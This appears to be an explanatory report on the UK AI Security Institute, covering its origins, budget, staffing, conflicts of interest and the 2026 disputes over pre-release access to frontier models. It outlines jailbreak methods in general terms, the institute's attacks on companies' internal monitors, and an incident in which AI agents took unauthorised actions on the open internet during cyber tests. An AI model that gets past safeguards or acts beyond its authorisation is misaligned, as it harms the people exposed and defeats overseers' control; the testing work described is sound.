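# The UK AI Security Institute as a government model for testing frontier AI

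## What the May 2026 profile described

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to block such uses. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched it on 2 November 2023, at the close of an international summit at Bletchley Park. In the launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government tasked it with testing models both before and after their release. The government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. Companies including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) voluntarily take part in the testing.

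On 24 May 2026 the New York Times published a profile of the institute by Adam Satariano, *Inside the British Lab Hunting for Dangers Lurking in A.I.* The Star in Malaysia ran the same text under the title *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The profile's main claim is that the institute's work is becoming a blueprint for other governments. That is a large claim about an organisation less than three years old, and the newspaper supported it with smaller claims about people, money and results.

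### The claims

The New York Times reported that the institute had roughly 100 employees from Britain's intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including former OpenAI and Google staff. It put the institute's government funding at £360 million but did not give the period this covers. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was to get about $10 million in 2026.

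The newspaper reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini. The institute said its testers had induced AI systems to explain how to make chemical and biological weapons and to plan and carry out cyberattacks. The article opens with one such session, in which four experts get a recipe for anthrax from a chatbot. Xander Davies, who leads the attacking team, said that when testers find a fault, they tell the company, which tries to repair it and reports back. In April 2026 the institute became the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had kept from the public because it feared the model's hacking ability.

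The argument for treating the institute as a blueprint is that most governments lack the technical knowledge to police AI, so they depend on the companies to police themselves. Hiring people who have built such systems gives the state that knowledge to use in its decisions. The profile lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as countries with similar institutes, and adds that the Trump administration was considering rules somewhat like the British approach. Within ten days of the profile, on 2 June, President Trump signed an order under which federal officials may vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Fortune, 2026).

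### The reservations

"Many fear the institute's work is insufficient," the newspaper wrote. The first reason it gave was that the institute has no regulatory power. Six months later, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explained that without this power the institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model and relies on the laboratories' goodwill.

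The institute's researchers also receive no information about how the top models are trained and created, according to the profile. A tester who has only the finished model must infer what it learned from how it answers, and may miss an ability that different prompts or a little extra training would have revealed. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the institute's researchers often cannot fine-tune the models they test (train them further on chosen material) and may therefore underestimate what the models can do at their best.

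The institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is justified, because published instructions for defeating a chatbot's defences would mostly help people who want to defeat them. But it leaves outsiders with little means of judging the work. The *Trends Report* does not name the companies or models beside its results, so readers cannot tell from it whose defences were weakest.

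The last reservation is about pay. Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to do what some of them called a government "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay permanently.

The Economist had covered much of the same ground three months before the New York Times, in "Britain is the closest the world has to an AI safety inspector" (19 February 2026). It reported that the institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release, that it offered a free testing platform called Inspect, and that it had caught serious weaknesses that could help someone develop biological weapons, early enough for them to be fixed before launch. The Economist's headline compared Britain with the rest of the world at that time, and "closest" was accurate because the institute tests by agreement,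 whereas a factory inspector can usually enter without an invitation. The New York Times's claim was about other countries imitating Britain, which needs evidence from those countries. By May, Mythos had also raised the institute's standing in the press. Olson (2026), in *'Dangerous' Mythos Is Showcasing London's AI Skills*, a Bloomberg column of 7 May, argued that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI.

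### What the testers test

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as Mythos was in April 2026. The models that qualify change quickly. According to the AI Security Institute, the best models of late 2023 almost never completed a software task that would take a person an hour, but by mid-2025 the best ones succeeded more than 40% of the time.

Testers run a capability evaluation to find out what such a model can do. One of the institute's evaluations is a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Human experts, mostly with doctorates in the field, score 38% on it because the questions are deliberately hard. The testers give each new model the same questions and compare the results. In 2022 models did clearly worse than the experts, but by 2025 the best model's score was about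 60% higher than the experts'.

Developers add safeguards that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests, so a high score does not mean that any member of the public can use the ability. One common safeguard is training the model to decline, as when a chatbot answers "I'm sorry I can't help with that." Another is a second program that monitors the conversation and stops a harmful answer before the user sees it. So there are two separate things to measure: what a model can do, and how hard it is for someone who shouldn't have access to that ability to get past the safeguards.

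The second job falls to a red team, testers who act as attackers to find weaknesses before real attackers do. They might write to a chatbot in a language or code that it can process but the weaker monitoring program cannot. An input or method that works is called a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks are simple. According to the profile, academics in Italy used poetry to get bomb-related instructions out of a model.

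Pre-deployment testing means doing any of this before the developer releases the model. Most of its value comes from the timing, because users could already have exploited a weakness that testers find after launch. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025.

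### A testing body and a regulator

People who write about the institute often compare its work to the testing of medicines. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likened it to crash-testing a car or trialling a new drug. In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said that new models should be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Hassett was referring to drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration, the American medicines regulator, rather than to drug trials, and the institute does not approve models.

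British medicines law is based on regulation 46 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* (2012), which bans anyone from selling or supplying an unauthorised medicine, or offering to. A company that wants to sell a new drug must therefore apply for an authorisation and provide evidence from trials, which it normally arranges and pays for itself. The regulator reviews the evidence and can refuse the application, in which case the company cannot legally sell the drug.

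The British state tests frontier AI models, a job that drug companies do for their own medicines, but it does not approve or block their release as a drug regulator would. Ministers wrote in the institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), that it "is not a regulator", that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that it would hold no responsibility for release decisions. A developer can decline to submit a model. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports that the two companies might keep new models from the institute. If a developer does submit a model and the testers find something alarming, the developer still decides whether to launch it.

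Part of the reason is the state of the science. The same paper acknowledges that evaluations may not be able to establish the full limits of a model's abilities or provide assurance that its safeguards work. A drug trial tests a fixed substance at a known dose for a stated illness, whereas a general-purpose model has no single stated use and its developer can alter it after release. Certifying a model as safe would therefore claim more than the tests can show. This is a fair argument against certificates, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to submit models for testing, because a government can require tests without declaring the model safe.

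The British regulators with a say over AI are separate from the institute. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes an approach in which these regulators look at how people use AI in particular settings. The institute has not asked to become a regulator. In October it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Ministers may want something firmer. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in the same month they proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems.

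### What can be checked

Readers can check many of the profile's factual claims against public documents. The AI Security Institute publishes its funding, staff numbers and leaders' careers on its website, and lists its pay scale in job advertisements such as the *Expression of Interest* for its red team.

| Claim in the profile | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|
| About 100 staff; £360 million | The institute's website |
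| Former OpenAI and Google staff | The institute's website |
| Pay of up to £145,000 | Job advertisements |
| Safety gaps in every model tested | The *Trends Report*, in general terms |
| No regulatory power | The founding paper of 2023 |
| Staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay | Interviews |
| AI company leaders' warnings to Sunak in 2023 | Sunak's recollection |
| Other governments treat it as a template | Partly documents, partly interviews |

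Some of these claims need checking. The *Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every one of the more than 30 systems tested but doesn't name them, so the statement about Claude and Gemini needs another source. The claim that researchers learn nothing about how companies train their models seems to conflict with the AI Security Institute's website, which advertises "privileged access to their development approaches". Either one of the two accounts is wrong or they use "development" in different senses. Official papers can show that another country has an institute and works with the British one. The AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart on 25 May, the day after the profile appeared. Whether Australia used the British institute as a blueprint is a matter of judgement, and the article relies on that of Olivia Shen of the United States Studies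 Centre in Sydney.

Shen had helped organise a visit to Australia by Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, but she is still the most independent of the six people the newspaper quotes by name. Davies, Leung, the interim director Adam Beaumont and the chair Ian Hogarth all worked for the institute, and Sunak created it. When Sunak told the reporter that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", he was repeating a line from the UK government's 2023 launch announcement. The praise may be accurate, but it comes largely from people with a stake in the institute. The article names none of the critics and refers to them only as "many". Their complaints about legal powers and pay are among the easiest claims in the article to verify. The opening account of the anthrax session is among the hardest, because the newspaper agreed not to say which chatbot gave way.

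## Money, staff and place in government

Sunak traces the institute to a meeting he held at 10 Downing Street in 2023 with the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to his account in a profile carried by The Star, they told him that AI was improving ever faster and would affect national security, employment and the way the state works. He recalled that the speed had surprised them too. The Star's text quotes nobody else who was at the meeting.

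In April 2023, Sunak and his technology secretary announced what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. The leading AI companies promised it priority access to their systems. In the founding paper of November 2023, the UK government turned the taskforce into the institute. Its research team became the core of the new body, its advisory board carried on, and the investor Ian Hogarth stayed as chair. The taskforce's two other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, went to policy officials. The institute therefore opened with staff and promises of access that the taskforce had secured months earlier, which a government copying it from nothing would not have.

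The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and had no separate legal existence. Ministers can rename, redirect or move such a unit without new legislation, and they have since done all three with the institute.

### The change of name

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The announcement came days after an international AI summit in Paris, according to *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a notice from ADS, the trade body for aerospace and defence firms.

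Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave his reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the word "security" matched what the public expected of such a body and better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was handling through other programmes. He had told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers let people download them, and had set up a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle kept one concern from the older "safety" agenda, writing that ministers could not ignore the possibility that models themselves could cause harm without any malicious user.

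In a statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described these as the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, in which ministers listed four early priorities for testing, including AI's effects on society, such as biased outputs and systemic discrimination. They also put both safety and security in scope, but they used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from theft and tampering, while Kyle used "security" to cover national security and crime. The change therefore dropped a stated area of work, though some social research remained. The AI Security Institute's website still lists research on how AI could sway people's views.

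The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, criticised the change on other grounds. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was worried about the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. Khlaaf (2025) took it as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. She thought the models were themselves a security risk there, because hackers can exploit their weaknesses and adversaries can extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the prospect of the AI Security Institute investigating these risks, but feared that piecemeal or superficial checks, done in the name of security, would clear the models for use before they were ready. She wanted evaluation to be independent and "insulated from industry partnerships".

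The institute can partly answer the first point because it does not declare any system safe, though a defence buyer could still treat a reassuring test result as approval. Its answer to the second point is much weaker. Kyle described the work in his statement as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the companies, and without those partnerships the institute would have no unreleased models to test.

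### Into the centre of government

In autumn 2025 the institute's founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved up to run AI policy at DSIT, and Adam Beaumont replaced him as interim director. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*. Transformer's news report *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted the choice as cementing the institute's focus on national security. It added that Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had also been the Prime Minister's AI adviser since August.

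In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. The institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body that combines Downing Street with the core functions of the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. (The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet issued that week, gives the destination only as the Cabinet Office.) Responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI across the public sector moved too. The new office also has an "AI Taskforce" to drive overall strategy, which shares only its name with the taskforce of 2023.

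The move brought the institute closer to the Prime Minister but involved a reorganisation. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, asked for reassurance that the institute could keep up its momentum. He said that setting up an organisation takes twelve months, and that AI companies produce about three generations of frontier models in that time. He seems to have been referring to the new business and science department, which had more to assemble. The institute moved as a working unit, so its delay may have been shorter.

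In August, Henry de Zoete became director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer, while Beaumont was going back to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had been the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until July 2024 and had led the work to set up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He had also founded a technology start-up, Look After My Bills. Burnikell already worked at the institute, although UKTN wrote that both men would "join". His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, lists him as head of safety in the original taskforce and then as a leader of the institute's research unit. A Labour government had given the director's job to a former adviser to a Conservative prime minister, which suggests that support for the institute does not depend much on party.

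### What the £360 million covers

The profile's figure of £360 million does not appear in the earlier official budgets, which have to be pieced together. In June 2025 Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025) reported that the institute would get £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. DSIT (2025) then broke the sum down by financial year (April to March) in its research budget, and DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* revised the figure for the year then ending.

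| Period | Planned funding |
|---|---|
| Taskforce, from 2023 | £100 million |
| 2025/26 | £66 million, later £69 million |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year, £240 million in all |
| Announced in October 2026 | £120 million extra |

The budgets from April 2025 to March 2030, as they stood when the profile appeared, total £309 million, which is £51 million short. Earlier spending might account for the difference, but it is hard to trace. DSIT recorded no research spending by the institute in 2024/25, saying the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26". The institute had opened in November 2023, so DSIT presumably meant the date when the institute got its own line in the accounts.

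Two calculations give exactly £360 million. The first is £60 million a year for the six years from 2024/25 to 2029/30. This would fit the founding paper's promise to continue the taskforce's 2024/25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, but it ignores the higher budget for 2025/26. The second adds the £240 million to the £120 million announced in October 2026, but that announcement came five months after the profile. The first explanation is more likely, but it is still a guess.

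Whichever is right, £360 million must be a total for several years, since no single year's budget comes near it. The newspaper compared it with the American CAISI's roughly $10 million for 2026 alone. Britain's budget for one year is £60 million, or about $80 million at the profile's exchange rate, which is about eight times the American figure. Using the £360 million total, or $480 million, makes the ratio appear to be 48.

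Eight to one is still a wide gap. Besides its budget, the institute has priority access to the government's research supercomputers, which it shares with other researchers. The supercomputer programme is worth more than £1.5 billion.

The yearly figures show that, before October 2026, the government planned to cut the institute's annual funding from £69 million to £60 million, a drop of 13%, and then hold it there, so it would buy less each year as prices rose. DSIT described the money as enough to "maintain current operations", but warned that its figures were only a guide. In mid-2026 the institute's website still advertised £66 million a year.

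### The October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026, ahead of the national Budget, the government set out about £600 million of spending on AI security. The largest part was for biosecurity, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists "an additional £120 million" for the institute, a fifth of the package, to test new systems and develop technical standards. The Treasury did not specify which years this sum covers. If it covers the same four years as the existing £240 million, the institute's average budget would rise from £60 million to £90 million a year, and its funding would grow substantially instead of declining as planned.

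None of the money for the new AI Biosecurity Lab goes to the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the lab as an independent non-profit organisation that will use AI to detect biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The institute tests whether AI could help someone cause disease. The two are easy to confuse because both deal with AI and biological weapons, and because the government cites the institute as a model for how the lab will recruit.

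The lab's headline figure of "up to £300 million" combines £100 million from the state with up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies are offering credits for using their models, along with access and technical support, rather than cash, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. Stan added that the government had not named a director, site or start date, or said over what period it would spend its £100 million.

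Another £65 million of the package is for monitoring diseases and developing medical countermeasures, which brings the biosecurity total to £165 million. Cyber defence gets £130 million, split between a "National Cyber Shield" and a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

### Pay and recruitment

Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), which is high for the British civil service but low for anyone who could work at a frontier AI company. The ceiling probably reflects what government is willing to pay its officials rather than what the institute can afford. If 100 people all earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, around a fifth of the £69 million budget for 2025/26. Pensions, other staff, computing and more than £15 million in research grants take up some of the rest, but there would still be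 room to pay a few dozen specialists more.

So the institute has to offer something else. Its red team can attack the newest models from several rival companies with the state's backing, which no single developer can offer. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads the team, went there from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Leung previously led the governance team at OpenAI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

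British law requires departments to choose civil servants on merit, after fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which polices this requirement, allows exceptions, including temporary appointments and secondments, in which a person works in government for a time while still employed by another organisation. The founding paper anticipated secondments from AI companies, and ministers thanked the companies and charities that had already expressed interest in lending people. These arrangements suit the "tour of duty" that some staff described to the New York Times. The institute also advertises jobs openly, as it did for its red team, but its public account of its workforce does not give the share of staff who came by each route.

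Short stays keep the institute's knowledge current, because new staff arrive knowing how the companies work now. But the institute must recruit constantly, and people who leave take with them experience of tests that it may not have published. Beaumont's term as interim director lasted less than a year.

The profile's figure of "roughly 100 employees" is probably too low. DSIT (2026), in its annual report for the year to March 2026, put the institute at over 100 technical staff. The institute's website gives the same number for technical staff and mentions policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so the total is larger than 100, though neither source states it. A government planning a similar institute would have to pay for people who negotiate with companies and brief ministers, as well as for researchers.

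### Conflicts of interest

An institute that hires from the companies it tests will employ people who own shares in those companies, have friends there or hope to go back. Hogarth's case is the best documented. He was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he said. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026, according to the profile, it could soon be worth $900 billion, or 225 times as much. The value of a stake held throughout would have grown by less than that, because the company issued new shares to later investors.

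A stake of that kind meant the chair could lose money if the institute found a serious problem with Claude, and perhaps gain if it found a problem with ChatGPT. Selling the stake removed that incentive, but he sold it after his appointment, so for a time he held both the shares and the post. The newspaper did not report how long this lasted or the sale price.

General civil service rules address some of the same issues for officials. Officials must declare shareholdings that they could use their position to benefit from, and their department can tell them to sell. Some need approval before taking a job outside government when they leave, and the department can set conditions such as a waiting period.

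These rules work much better on money a person already has than on money they hope to earn. A researcher on a two-year tour of duty may be testing a future employer's product, and a check made when the researcher leaves comes too late to affect how rigorously they tested it. Secondment from an AI company is more awkward, because the secondee already has a job there to return to.

Khlaaf's criticism also applies to the institute as a whole. Even if none of its staff owned shares in the companies, it would depend on their goodwill for access to their models, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them. The Biosecurity Lab adds to this concern because the Cabinet Office is setting it up with up to £200 million of in-kind help from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is separate from the institute, but the institute is now in the same part of government and tests both companies' models.

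A ban on hiring from industry would remove these conflicts, but also much of the institute's expertise. Ministers observed in the founding paper that most evaluation of advanced models was taking place inside the top companies, so most of the people who knew how to do it worked there. The institute could keep that expertise and still guard against favouritism by letting outsiders compare its results for each company. They can't do that with the *Trends Report*, which leaves out the names.

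## How the institute gets access to unreleased models

The institute can test a model before release only if the developer lends it a copy. Developers do this voluntarily under access agreements, which grew out of promises that companies made in 2023. Cointelegraph's *UK to get ‘early or priority access’ to AI models* covered one such promise, from Google and OpenAI, and noted that it was unclear what access Britain would receive. The wording was ambiguous because "early" access means having a model before the public does, while a company could give "priority" access to a model already on sale.

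The promise became more specific at the Bletchley Park summit that November. Greg Clark, who then chaired the House of Commons science committee, described the outcome as an agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute. The institute says it had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024.

According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, Clark's committee reported shortly before the general election of July 2024 that the institute could not get access to some developers' models for the pre-release tests that were supposed to be a focus of its work. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to report its reasons. Ministers could have done that without a new law, but they would have risked annoying companies whose next model the institute also wanted to test.

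Access widened over the next two years. In April 2024 the institute agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. The two published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. In 2025 the British institute examined a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. In May 2026 it began a collaboration with Microsoft.

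On 3 August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that the institute had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that the United States was the only other country with such access. His claim did not cover Chinese models. Several leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters, so the institute can test them without permission, but only after release.

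### What a developer hands over

Anthropic, at least, gives the institute more than the finished model with safeguards switched on that a paying customer gets. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations that the public could not use and internal security information. It said the researchers also worked with early safeguards and with data from classifiers, the programs that monitor conversations for dangerous content.

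These extras make the tests more informative. If a chatbot fails to write a working cyberattack, a customer can't tell whether it lacks the skill or a safeguard stopped it. Testers who can turn the safeguards off can measure the skill directly, as the institute did in its cyber tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in 2026. The institute has also attacked the monitors that AI companies use internally and published early lessons from that work in July.

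The main omission from Anthropic's list is how it trained the models. That may explain why the New York Times profile and the institute's website seem to disagree on this point. The website's phrase "development approaches" could fairly describe access to half-finished models and early safeguards, even if the institute saw no training data.

Knowing how a model was trained would help testers interpret their results. Suppose a model does badly on questions about viruses. If its developer removed virology papers from the training data, the model probably lacks the knowledge, and testers could check how easily someone might restore it. If the developer only trained the model to refuse, the knowledge is still there and a good jailbreak might bring it out. Companies have reason to withhold this information, since their training methods are among their most valuable secrets and the institute's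 staff may later work for a competitor.

METR, an American non-profit evaluator, had a different kind of access for its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR saw examples that the company had left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A tester with access only to the model would have been unlikely to discover this, because it concerns how the company supervises its models. Reading about past failures is also a poor substitute for attacking the model, so a government would ideally have both kinds of access.

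### How much time the testers get

President Trump's voluntary scheme of June 2026 was meant to give American officials 30 days with a model before its wider release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. A month is long enough for testers to find a fault, the company to fix it and the testers to try again, whereas a few days may be long enough only to find the fault.

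The institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April shows why the last step matters. After the institute found a weakness in the model's safeguards, OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute could not check the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), which complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that the released version was safe.

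A company can give the institute pre-deployment access without letting it test the version that is eventually deployed. An early copy gives the testers more time, but the developer is more likely to change the model or its safeguards afterwards. A copy from the day before launch would be nearly identical to the product but would leave no time to test it. The testers therefore need an early version to look for faults, then a late one to check that the faults have been fixed.

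### Washington takes control of the guest list

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected partners. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model, and it tested the model's hacking ability. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was well ahead of earlier models on simulated multi-step attacks.

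The same ability worried the US government. In June it placed an export control order on Anthropic, and the company withdrew its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The Commerce Department was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. In July the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, the version for general use.

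Two White House offices also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. By July, officials were deciding which organisations could use the two companies' most capable cybersecurity models, according to a CNBC report covered in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

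None of this had yet shut out the institute. Ticong pointed out that Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 only to selected American organisations after a US government review, but British officials could still test it. So when Narayan praised Britain's access in August, he had some reason to think Washington treated the institute differently from foreign customers.

### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It describes the two as the same model, with looser safeguards on Mythos for biology and cybersecurity. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the institute before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it.

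The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeated the Financial Times's statement that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute. That is hard to reconcile with what MPs reported in 2024. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, made the narrower and more plausible claim that this was the first time Anthropic had withheld one.

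The company said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The restriction explains the absence of other customers but not of the testers, who had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction.

There are at least two plausible explanations for why Anthropic held back the next model. One is pressure from Washington, which later reporting supports. The other is an incident during the institute's own cyber tests, in which AI agents, most of them running on Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions on the open internet. After the institute disclosed the incident in August, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its security, which would have given it its own reason to hold the model back. Anthropic has not publicly said which explanation is right, or whether both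 are.

The British government avoided criticising the company, although MPs had called two years earlier for uncooperative developers to be named. The Cabinet Office said that the institute continued "to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and a spokesperson added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the same week. This restraint may have been sensible, since ministers wanted the access back.

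Once Fable 5.1 was on sale, the institute could presumably have tested it as an ordinary customer and learned how well the public version's safeguards worked. But those safeguards would also have blocked many of the cyber and biology tasks that testers use to measure a model's abilities, and users could already have exploited any fault the testers found.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico cited one person familiar with the matter and one senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6.

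A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Neither that official nor the American one was named, so the request is well supported, but no one has publicly acknowledged making it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged under his own name that it lacked access to Anthropic's model, which confirms the gap but not who caused it. Politico got no comment from Anthropic, and Bloomberg got none from OpenAI. The White House did not answer either outlet.

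The senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official told Politico that the developers were American and that the White House had applied the same policy to every new frontier model, Stan reported. The request was for the Americans to get access first and the British afterwards. That could be consistent with the institute's testing of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, but only if American agencies had already finished with that model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it completed in August, so outsiders had little chance of checking the policy.

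The security argument has some merit. A model that finds software flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders, so a government will want to repair its own systems before more people can use the model. Each extra copy or account must also be protected, and the institute's August incident probably weakened its case for access.

But the institute reports the faults it finds to American companies, so keeping a model from it leaves more faults for American users to discover. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called withholding Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that the institute had more capacity overall than CAISI. It is also not clear that someone trying to steal a model would start in London. Geoffrey Irving, whom *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes as a former chief scientist of the institute, told the Guardian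 that the AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank in London, called the news about Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come", according to The Next Web. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and could see a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride said it would be "unserious" for any British AI strategy to depend on the institute for more than another two years.

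### Which models missed the tests

The evidence is much stronger for Mythos 5.1 than for the three models that followed it. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly linked the White House request to these launches and said this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Politico's account, as other outlets relayed it, referred to "new models" in general and gave only Mythos 5.1 as an example of Anthropic complying.

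| Model | Release in 2026 | Tested by the institute first? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Financial Times report; acknowledgement by the institute's director |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Cabinet Office statement |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not | Kelly, drawing on Politico |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Kelly, drawing on Politico |
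| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Unclear | No evaluation on the institute's blog by 25 November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Unclear | No evaluation on the institute's blog by 25 November |

### The reversal, and the November releases

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. Butcher, again according to the Telegraph, credited private lobbying by Narayan and listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as the developers whose unreleased models the institute could test again. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear whether Google DeepMind had ever stopped giving access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the White House and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the change.

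Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The institute had been without Mythos 5.1 for longer than that, as Anthropic had released the model 40 days before the Telegraph's story. The reversal only removed an obstacle to sharing the model, and companies are still free not to share their models with the institute.

The November releases were the first big test of whether access had returned. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. As of 25 November, AISI's blog had no evaluation of any of these models, and its newest entries were from 26 October.

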